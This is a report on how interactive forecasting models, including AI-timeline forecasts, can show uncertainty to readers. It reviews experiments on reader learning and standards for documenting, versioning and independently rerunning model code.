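Adding a control to a chart may affect how people explore it more than how many items they explore. *ReVISit 2* (2025) repeated an earlier study in which some participants could search a chart and others could not. Both groups explored about the same number of items. In one chart, participants who searched spent an average of 7.7 seconds on items they had searched for and 2.6 seconds on others. They often looked up things that concerned them personally, such as their own industry.

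Click counts cannot show whether readers learned anything, and asking them is not much better. *User Engagement in Visualization* (2026), a review of 243 papers, finds that many studies rely on a few participant quotations or a single rating question.

### Guessing before looking

The most careful learning experiments test whether people learn more when they predict data before seeing it. Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (*Explaining the Gap*, 2017) recruited 378 people online and showed them how different ethnic groups in two American states voted in 2008. Some participants first saw a chart with one group's figures missing, drew in their guess, and then saw the real figures beside it. The control group retyped a paragraph, so that they also did some work, and then saw only the finished chart. Everyone later tried to recall the figures.

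People who had guessed were closer by 2.3 percentage points on average, and by 4.1 points if they had also written an explanation of the difference. But people who wrote an explanation without guessing did nearly as well, at 3.5 points, so the benefit may come from thinking hard about the data in any form. It also had limits:

- Guessing did not help people who read the figures as text. They remembered them better than the people who saw charts, by about 3.8 points on average.
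- With familiar data, on the calories in fast food, nothing helped.
- With unfamiliar data, from an experiment on mice, guessing helped only when people also explained the gap or received feedback on it.
- About three-quarters of the recalled values erred in the same direction as the person's original guess.

The participants recalled the figures in the same session, which lasted about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have remembered a week later. Most readers are unfamiliar with AI forecasts, so the result with the mouse data is the most relevant. A page that asks readers for a guess should then comment on that guess. If the aim is for people to remember a date, a plain sentence may work as well as a clever chart.

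Guessing can also improve judgement. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which participants had to work out the true relationship from samples of data, some of which showed a misleading pattern by chance. Those who drew the relationship they expected before seeing the data made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than a control group who gave their view only afterwards. Extra displays that pointed out conflicting evidence or the sample's uncertainty brought no further improvement.

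Readers may remember and judge better without changing their minds. The review *Telling stories with data* (2023) cites a study in which asking people for their prior beliefs did not make a data story shift their attitudes more.

### Climate simulators with and without the role-play

The most thoroughly studied public simulators are about climate policy. C-ROADS calculates the warming that would follow from each country's emissions, and En-ROADS covers policies such as carbon prices and electrification. Both run in seconds or less, and teachers usually combine them with a role-play.

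In World Climate, a game built around the C-ROADS simulator, participants form six delegations and negotiate emissions cuts. The organiser types their pledges into the simulator, which displays the resulting temperature. The first round of pledges always falls short, typically giving about 3.3°C of warming by 2100. Participants ask why, hear that carbon dioxide keeps building up as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants absorb, and negotiate again. As in the chart experiments, they commit to an expectation and then see how wrong it was.

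*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,042 participants in 39 sessions of a climate role-play game across eight countries. After the game, people knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and wanted to learn and do more. Americans who opposed government regulation gained as much as the others. Participants' intention to act grew with their sense of urgency, but was not linked to how much they learned.

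This study compared the same people before and after, with no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the simulator from that of the negotiation, the organiser's talk or simply spending an afternoon on the subject. Newer work has similar weaknesses. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) studied a role-play that uses En-ROADS. Climate Interactive, which helped build the simulator, reports in *New Study* (2025) that there were over 1,200 participants, many of whom later took real-world action that they credited to the game. *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* used surveys before and after workshops for leaders, including members of Congress and mayors. UMass Lowell reports that most of them said the interactive parts had taught them more than conventional methods, but that is their own impression of what they learned.

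Only one of these climate studies isolated the effect of using the simulator. *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection* (Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler, 2024) recruited 271 German students and analysed answers from 249. Three randomly assigned groups spent eight minutes using En-ROADS to find a way to limit warming to 1.5°C, with different amounts of guidance. A control group spent the same time studying two screenshots, one of which showed a solution.

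Users of the simulator rated carbon pricing and new zero-carbon technology as more effective than the control group did, and renewable energy subsidies and fossil fuel taxes as less effective. They also felt much more confident that tools like En-ROADS could help them tell good climate policies from bad ones. But their ratings of nine actual proposals, from a UN conference and the German government's coalition agreement, did not differ from the control group's, and neither did their concern about the climate or their willingness to act.

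Part of the gap in confidence comes from the comparison itself, since the control group rated the usefulness of a tool they had never used. The study could also have missed small effects on how people judged the nine proposals. Even so, people became more confident in their ability to judge policies, with no sign that they judged real ones differently.

### Ways of drawing uncertainty

A forecasting page can show the spread of possible dates in several ways. An **interval** is a bar between two percentiles. It takes little space but doesn't show how the probability is distributed inside it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, but his median was ten months after the start, so half of the probability inside the bar was in about the first quarter of its length.

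A **density curve** is higher where a date is more likely. It shows the lopsided shape, but readers have to compare areas by eye to estimate a probability. A **quantile dot plot** replaces the area with a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each is worth 5%, so a reader who counts seven dots before 2029 knows that the chance is 35%. **Animated samples** show one possible outcome at a time, several per second, to show how much the outcomes vary. Koonchanok and colleagues used animation while people were stating their beliefs, changing the points on the chart five times a second to show the data those beliefs implied.

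Experiments generally favour displays that show uncertainty as outcomes people can count. *Imagining Replications* (Hullman, Kay and colleagues, 2017) found that showing separate outcomes instead of a continuous distribution can help people remember how much an experiment's results vary. Participants who first drew their own predictions also got better at predicting how repeats of new experiments would turn out. In a 2016 experiment on bus arrival times by Kay and other colleagues, people's probability estimates varied somewhat less with quantile dot plots than with density curves.

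In 2015, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar compared animated samples with error bars and density shapes. People usually answered questions about a single quantity with similar accuracy on all three displays. They did much better with animation when they had to compare two or three quantities, for example to judge how often one would be larger than another. Dots should therefore be enough for a page that gives only the date of one milestone. Animation is more useful for questions about two milestones, such as how soon superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder, because each frame shows both dates from the same run, while separate intervals don't show which dates belong together.

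### One slider and a cloud of runs

A single curve that moves with a slider shows how sensitive the forecast is to one input, but not how uncertain all the inputs are together. The same page can also plot a cloud of simulated runs, which shows the overall spread without identifying which input causes it.

With its default settings, the AI Futures Project's three-parameter calculator gives a date of May 2028. A reader who thinks progress is faster might lower *D*, the time it takes for the speedup's excess over 1 to double, from 5 months to 3.5.

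Suppose the page also treats the present speedup as uncertain, with an 80% chance that it lies between 1.25x and 5x. (The range is invented, and the calculation assumes that the speedup's excess over 1 follows a bell curve on a scale of doublings.) Within that range, the excess goes from a quarter of its middle value to four times that value, or two doublings either way. The middle 80% of runs therefore extend two doubling times on each side of the single run.

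| | *D* = 5 months | *D* = 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| Middle 80% of runs | July 2027 to March 2029 | April 2027 to June 2028 |
| Dots before Christmas 2027, out of 20 | 5 | 12 |

If the screen showed only the single run, the reader would see the date jump to November 2027 and might conclude that full automation will arrive that year. The dots show that the change raised the chance from 25% to 60%, a big increase that still leaves a 40% chance of being wrong. A faint mark at the old date would show how far the forecast had moved.

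Fixing an input on the page narrows the spread of results, even though the reader has learned nothing. In the nine cases worked out earlier for this calculator, the waits ranged from 9 to 89 months when both the speedup and the doubling time varied, but only from 13 to 44 months with the doubling time fixed at five. The slider should therefore move the centre of the input's range without changing its width, and a separate control should let readers narrow the range if they are more certain than the author.

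Most visitors will not use the controls, so the dots should be visible when the page opens, with a sentence beneath them such as "If the doubling time were 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027". The New York Times did something similar for the 2016 Republican primaries. Its calculator simulated 100 random outcomes, and the article showed readers several scenarios with different winners before giving them sliders to make their own.

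### Understanding and unearned confidence

Interaction has two possible benefits, and the evidence is stronger for one than the other. The first is that a few determined readers can find mistakes, as they did in the election chart, and in the *AI 2027* code when somebody set the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds. For finding mistakes, it doesn't matter that only 2% of visitors touch an advanced control.

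The evidence that interactive models help ordinary readers understand the subject is much weaker. The controlled experiments found modest gains from making people commit to a guess or an explanation, which doesn't require sliders. Free exploration can also mislead readers. Koonchanok and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 60% of the insights people drew from exploring charts were false. Someone using an interactive model runs a similar risk if they try ten settings and remember the one that gave the date they expected.

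A rise in confidence like the one Landmann and colleagues measured would also be harder to justify for AI models than for climate models. C-ROADS closely reproduces the climate record since 1850 and the projections of much larger models, so people who learn how it behaves learn something about the climate. GATE shows people what its equations imply, but economists and AI researchers still dispute those equations.

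These experiments tested memory for voting figures, judgements about scatterplots and opinions on climate policy, and none used an AI forecast. Individual users have described their experience with AI playgrounds, as Benzell and Fradkin did with GATE, but they were experts who had chosen to try it. Their accounts can reveal faults in a page but are weak evidence of what a typical visitor learns.

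A simple experiment could test whether sliders give readers unearned confidence. *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (2020) randomly assigned participants to six conditions, which varied whether they saw a single estimate or its uncertainty and whether they first stated their own beliefs. An experiment on AI forecasts could randomly assign people to see a plain date, one moving curve, a cloud of runs, or the curve and cloud together. Besides reporting how sure they feel, participants should predict the model's output for settings they haven't tried and estimate the chance that the milestone arrives by a certain year. If the sliders raised their confidence without making those answers more accurate, the added confidence would be unearned.

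## Standards for documentation, versions and replication

Someone who wants to check or rebuild the forecasting model behind an interactive page needs a full description of the program, the program's files, and a record of which version produced which forecast; the page's sliders are little help. Ecologists, health economists and computer scientists wrote standards for these things years ago, and there is now some evidence about who follows them.

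### Describing what the program does

Agent-based simulations such as CovidSim follow many individual people, animals or firms as each acts on simple rules. Early descriptions of these simulations were often too incomplete for others to rebuild them. In 2006 a group of ecologists proposed a fixed format for such descriptions, the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) set out the current version in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* and argue that it could be used for any kind of simulation.

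An ODD description is a plain-language document, usually five to ten pages long, with seven elements in a fixed order. The right-hand column shows roughly what an ODD description of the *AI 2027* timelines code would contain.

| Element | What the authors describe | In the *AI 2027* code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and patterns | What the model is for, and which real patterns it should reproduce | Dating the superhuman coder; past time horizons |
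| 2. Entities, state variables and scales | What the model represents and which quantities change | One leading company, its AI system's time horizon, the speed of research |
| 3. Process overview and scheduling | What happens, in what order | Research advances, the horizon grows, research speeds up |
| 4. Design concepts | Eleven topics, including which results emerge and which the authors imposed | The authors imposed the shape of the growth curve |
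| 5. Initialization | Starting values | A 15-minute horizon; a start date apparently read from the computer's clock |
| 6. Input data | Outside data the program reads as it runs | No RE-Bench scores, despite the fitted curve in the write-up |
| 7. Submodels | Every process in full detail | The shrinking doublings and the speed-up formula |

Grimm and colleagues found that modellers tend to describe the model in their heads, so they offer the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". The *AI 2027* write-up also described the intended model, most visibly in presenting a RE-Bench curve that the code did not use. Writing the seventh element from the code would probably have exposed the speed-up bug too, because Lifland would have had to write down a formula he had not intended.

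Researchers had cited the 2006 ODD paper more than 2,200 times by late 2019, but the share of agent-based papers using ODD had grown significantly only in the life sciences and had changed little overall since 2011. New users found some of the terms confusing. Because the descriptions are long, they often end up in supplements that reviewers read less carefully, and some still lack the detail needed to rebuild the model. The 2020 update added guidance, a place to explain each design choice, and a template for a short summary. *Supplementary file S1* (Grimm, 2020) advises writing the full description first and summarising it afterwards.

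### Open descriptions and protected details

Health economists build models to estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost, and drug companies often pay for them. The guidance in *Model Transparency and Validation*, from a task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making (SMDM), reflects this. It asks modellers to give everyone a non-technical description of the model's purpose, funding, structure, inputs, results and limitations. It also asks them to write technical documentation detailed enough for an expert to evaluate the model and perhaps reproduce it, but they may share this part under an agreement that protects intellectual property.

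The task force also lists five ways to validate a model. Experts can judge whether its structure and inputs look reasonable, programmers can check the code, and modellers can compare the results with other models, with real data, and with events after the forecast. The task force considers the comparisons with real data and later events the strongest. The AI Futures Model was tested against later events in November 2026, when METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic fell outside almost all of Kokotajlo's August runs.

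Health economists do not seem to follow such guidance closely. *Considering research waste in economic evaluations of low-dose computed tomography screening* found that six of 45 economic evaluations of lung cancer screening published from 2014 onwards reported using a related checklist, CHEERS. Others may have followed it without saying so, but the reviewers could not extract all the model details they wanted from many of the papers. CHEERS covers all kinds of economic evaluation, so even full compliance would not make a model reproducible.

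### Files that people can find and reuse

The FAIR principles ask researchers to make their data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software* (Barker, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2022) adapts them to programs. Each version of a program should have its own permanent identifier, and the description of the software should stay available even if the software disappears. The program should also have a clear licence and a record of where it came from. Without a licence, people can usually read public code but have no clear permission to adapt it.

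*Making Biomedical Research Software FAIR* reduces the 17 FAIR principles for research software to five actions: follow standard programming practices, include descriptive metadata, add a licence, share the code in a repository, and list it in a registry. A forecaster could do the last four in an afternoon.

Barker and colleagues call the principles aspirational. They cite organisations that were adopting them as signs of early success, such as the Netherlands eScience Center, which requires a software management plan from every project it funds. Adoption is evidence of interest, but it is little evidence that the resulting programs are easier to reuse. Meeting every principle also doesn't ensure that a program's results are correct.

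### Badges for code that someone has tested

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers for their "artifacts", meaning the code, data and other files behind them. Volunteers on an evaluation committee usually test the files around the time a conference accepts the paper.

| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The files are in a permanent public archive |
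| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The files are complete and documented, and they work |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | Other people could readily adapt them |
| Results Reproduced | Another team got the main results with the authors' files |
| Results Replicated | Another team got them with files it developed independently |

ACM used to define its "Results Reproduced" and "Results Replicated" badges the other way round. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped the definitions to match other fields and began printing a version number on each badge. A paper with a version 1.0 "Results Replicated" badge therefore passed the test that ACM now calls "Results Reproduced". ACM did not change the old badges, so readers need the version number to know which definition applies.

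*A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,650 papers from software conferences held between 2011 and 2020. Papers with artifacts did not generally receive more citations, so authors had little career incentive to prepare them. Among papers whose artifact links the team found, 0.4% of those with the Available badge had no working link, compared with 9.7% of those without it.

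Part of that gap is due to age, because the badge dates from 2017 and newer links have had less time to break. Much of the rest is probably due to where authors put their files. About 1% of links with a permanent identifier were broken, compared with 4% of links to sites like GitHub, 12% to personal websites and 23% to university and other institutional websites. Some conferences therefore don't accept GitHub alone. The rules that secartifacts publishes for security conferences let authors use it while reviewers test the files, but then require a copy in a permanent archive such as Zenodo.

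The evidence that badges improve the code itself is weaker. Olszewski, Lu and Stillman found no significant change in the availability of artifacts at leading security conferences after the conferences set up evaluation committees. Artifacts that passed evaluation worked more often than the others, but authors with working code are also more likely to submit it. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found badges on 63 papers, about a tenth of its sample, and many of these still had faults such as missing library versions. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) points out that ACM's criteria define what each badge means but don't tell reviewers how to check it, which may be one reason for the faults.

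### A certificate from one independent rerun

CODECHECK, the service behind the CovidSim rerun, sets a lower standard. An author supplies the paper, code, data and instructions, and a volunteer "codechecker" tries to run the code (Nüst and Eglen, 2021, *CODECHECK*). If something breaks, the codechecker reports the problem and waits for the author to fix it. Once the code runs, the codechecker writes a certificate that lists the regenerated results and deposits it in an open archive with the files. By December 2020 the project had issued 25 certificates. Most checks took two to five hours of work, excluding computing time.

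In their slides *CODECHECK* (Eglen and Nüst, 2026), the scheme's founders say the test is whether the code was "reproducible once for someone else". The codechecker confirms that the program produces the expected files, but does not have to compare their contents with the paper or judge the method. In checking CovidSim, Eglen also compared its numbers with those in Report 9.

He says he has never failed in a reproduction, while most files in the bulk tests stopped with an error. Authors who volunteer for a check probably have better code than most, but the main reason for the gap is likely that a codechecker can ask the author what went wrong. A check is therefore worth arranging soon after publication, while the author still remembers how the program works.

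AI forecasts usually appear on websites without peer review, so checks after publication would suit them best. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) proposes that journals accept such checks from anyone. The checker's report would list the claims tested, the hardware and software, how the program used random seeds, and how far the results could differ and still count as a match. The paper does not count an AI agent's translation of the original code into another programming language as a replication, since any mistakes in the logic would probably survive. An agent's reconstruction of GATE from its published equations would count.

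### Keeping versions apart

A numbered release is a label such as "1.2" attached to one exact state of the files. METR numbers its time-horizon estimates this way, but the Full Takeoff Model has no numbered releases, which has caused confusion about its published dates.

A change log records what differs between releases. Epoch AI keeps one, with three entries, for the documentation of its database of AI systems, which many forecasters use. The June 2024 changes included a new definition of the "confidence" field, now based on 90% intervals. In May 2025, Epoch AI changed its formula for the electricity used in training to account for AI systems older than modern data centres, and moved some columns. In July 2025, it expanded the documentation to cover every AI system it records.

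The log is dated and easy to read, and any project could copy its format. But it lists a cosmetic change alongside one that altered numbers, and doesn't include the size of the numerical changes. Someone who had fitted a trend to the electricity figures would have to compare old and new copies of the data to find out how much they changed.

A forecasting model needs a more detailed log because its data, parameters and code change for different reasons. New data reflects a change in the world or in how people measure it. A new parameter may only mean that the forecaster has changed their mind, and new code often corrects a mistake in the old forecast.

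The three-parameter calculator can illustrate such a log, though all the revisions here are invented. Suppose its first version had a bug like the one in the *AI 2027* code, so that the whole speedup doubled every *D* months instead of only its excess over 1. The wait would then be *D* × log₂(*U*/*u*).

| Version | Type of change | What changed | Wait for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | – | First release, with *u* = 2, *D* = 5, *U* = 20 | 16.6 months |
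| 1.1 | Data | A new survey raises the present speedup, *u*, to 3 | 13.7 months |
| 1.2 | Parameter | The forecaster lowers the doubling time, *D*, to 4 months | 10.9 months |
| 2.0 | Code | The formula now doubles only the excess over 1 | 13.0 months |

The new data and the new parameter together brought the forecast forward by almost six months, and the bug fix pushed it back by two. The first and last results alone would show a reader only the net change of less than four months. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, as it did with the Reinhart–Rogoff errors, so the log should give the result after every step.

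The remaining practice is to keep old forecasts. The AI Futures Project keeps its own on dated pages, but these depend on the project's website. A forecaster can deposit each release in an archive like Zenodo, which issues a permanent identifier, and include a small file with the published median and percentiles. The record would then survive even if the website closed and the code stopped running.

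### The five AI models compared

Nobody wrote these standards for AI forecasts, and the publishers of the five AI models have not settled on a shared format. The general advice from the editors of *Futures* and from Sarma and colleagues does not include a common format for code, versions and corrections, so for now forecasters have to borrow from other fields. The five models have very different strengths by those fields' standards.

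| | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | *AI 2027* timelines | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What outsiders can get** | Notebook and spreadsheets | Code, with inputs in a separate spreadsheet | Equations | Code | Website that runs the model and explains its equations |
| **Sources for inputs** | Long report | Long report | References for nearly all | Yes, but many are personal estimates | Yes, but some evidence is private |
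| **Reasons for defaults** | Yes, except a rule for one adjustment | Yes | Yes, for nearly all | Missing for the 10% change in doubling time | Yes, with many admitted guesses |
| **Older versions** | 2020 files left in place | Change history, no numbered releases | Documentation rewritten, playground apparently gone | Separate folder for the May 2025 version | Dated page for each forecast |
| **Changes announced** | Revised forecast in a 2022 post | Two dates, no version given for either | Documentation silent on the playground's removal | May 2025 update unannounced, most later changes dated | Post with each revision |
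| **Outside review** | Several reviewers, one review published later | Comments on the draft, one review posted | One published review | Critiques after release | Comparison with METR's simpler model |
| **Reporting errors** | Request for feedback | Comments on the draft | Email address for bugs | Payments for mistakes | Comments under posts |

GATE has the most systematic documentation, but its users can't resolve the contradictions they find in it. Epoch AI asked them to email bugs in the playground, but without the code they could only report odd results. The *AI 2027* write-up described its model much less well, yet outsiders found its main errors within two months because they could read the program and the project paid for corrections. The number of known errors in a model therefore depends as much on how open it is as on how good it is.

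In the review that Epoch AI published, Ben Golub examined GATE's economics and presentation. He asked for the reasons behind its formulas, especially the one that makes rapid expansion expensive, and for a clearer account of how the cost of running an AI system changes with its size. An ODD description would have answered much of this. His review did not include a test of the software. Several people have rerun the code for two other models, the biological anchors notebook and *AI 2027*, mainly to try other inputs or look for faults. A certificate would also record which published numbers they could reproduce.

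### What compliance costs

**Authors' time** is the most obvious obstacle to sharing models. For *Publication of Decision Model Source Code* (2019), Emerson, Bacon and colleagues emailed 248 health economists to invite them to post their models in a public collection. Eighteen replied and four posted a model. Of the 13 who refused, six said they would first have to document the code, three wanted to improve it and three were worried about intellectual property. We can't tell much about why the others didn't reply, but the low response suggests that economists saw no duty to share. Sharing is also uncommon in epidemiology. Under a quarter of the 1,338 papers in *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* shared code or data, with no major difference between 2019 and 2021, despite the row over CovidSim in between.

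Evaluating artifacts also takes reviewers' time. EuroSys, a computer systems conference, needed 98 committee members to do it in 2025, and artifact reviewers typically handle one to three each. AI agents could take over some of this work and could also draft an ODD description from the code. Modelers would still have to read the draft, and might then discover that their program differs from what they intended.

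Maintenance is harder to pay for because the work continues after the grant ends. Papers with Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to their code and benchmark results, joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 with a promise to stay neutral, open and free. It disappeared in mid-2025, and López-Moreno and colleagues say that some of its records cannot be fully recovered. CODECHECK relies on volunteers and grants, and in 2026 its founders were still looking for money to pay an editor.

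An interactive playground is expensive to keep online because its server and libraries need regular maintenance, while archived files need almost none. A team that runs out of money can deposit the code, the last set of inputs and a table of results before it shuts the page down. Visitors can no longer use the sliders, but someone with programming skills can still run the model.

Modellers can't publish **private inputs**, however hard they work. The AI Futures Model has two, METR's redacted evidence from Anthropic and the private estimate that informs Kokotajlo's figure for the present speedup. Health economists have the same problem with patient records and company data, and have tried several solutions. Besides the agreements that the ISPOR-SMDM task force allows, Emerson and colleagues suggest releasing a version of the model that leaves most assumptions open and protects only the confidential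 parts. *Living HTA* demonstrates another approach, which separates the model from the data and keeps the sensitive numbers on a server. The analysis can then rerun automatically whenever the data change.

An AI company could let outside forecasters run their models on its internal data in this way. It might still refuse, because a forecast can reveal the number behind it. In the three-parameter calculator, anyone who knows the date, *D* and *U* can work out *u* exactly. Forecasters can at least publish their result with and without the private input, so that readers who don't trust the private estimate know how much could depend on it. For example, replacing Kokotajlo's figure with the top of METR's published range makes the calculated wait a year longer.

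### Matching the requirements to the use

A model built in two weeks to explore an idea should not need a ten-page description. If a government plans to rely on the forecast, however, a ten-page description and a few hours of independent checking are a small effort given the importance of the decision.

| | Two-week model | Model that informs policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Description** | A page with every equation, and a source or the word "guess" beside each input | A full ODD description written from the code |
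| **Files** | Exact code and data, with a licence, in a permanent archive | The same for every release, with automated tests |
| **Versions** | Forecaster's name and date beside each result | Numbered releases and a log that gives the result after each change |
| **Rerun** | A colleague runs it on another computer | An independent certificate with a stated tolerance |
| **Uncertainty** | Reruns with different values for the two or three shakiest inputs | Runs that vary all the influential inputs together |
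| **Review** | Optional | Outside experts on the equations, and someone else on the code |
| **Private inputs** | A note saying which they are | Results with and without them, and an auditor who can see them |
| **Errors** | A contact address | Payments for mistakes and a public list of corrections |
| **Upkeep** | A note saying that nobody maintains it | A named maintainer and a budget |

The left-hand column should take about a day to complete. The rerun can be free, since ZBW's *Codecheck* page describes an exchange in which researchers who check someone else's code get their own checked in return.

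Authors often can't tell how important their model will become. Reinhart and Rogoff's short note was cited in a national budget plan, and CovidSim began as a flu model. Some of the work, such as writing a fuller description or hiring a reviewer, can wait until a model becomes important. But every author should save the exact files, inputs and dates on the day of publication, however small the model, because nobody may be able to recover them after a few years of edits and updated libraries.

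The organisation that wants to use the forecast can then pay for the rest. Emerson and colleagues suggest that public bodies such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on whether treatments are worth their cost, could require contractors to publish their models. A government department that cites an AI forecast could do the same and pay for the independent rerun before relying on the predicted date.
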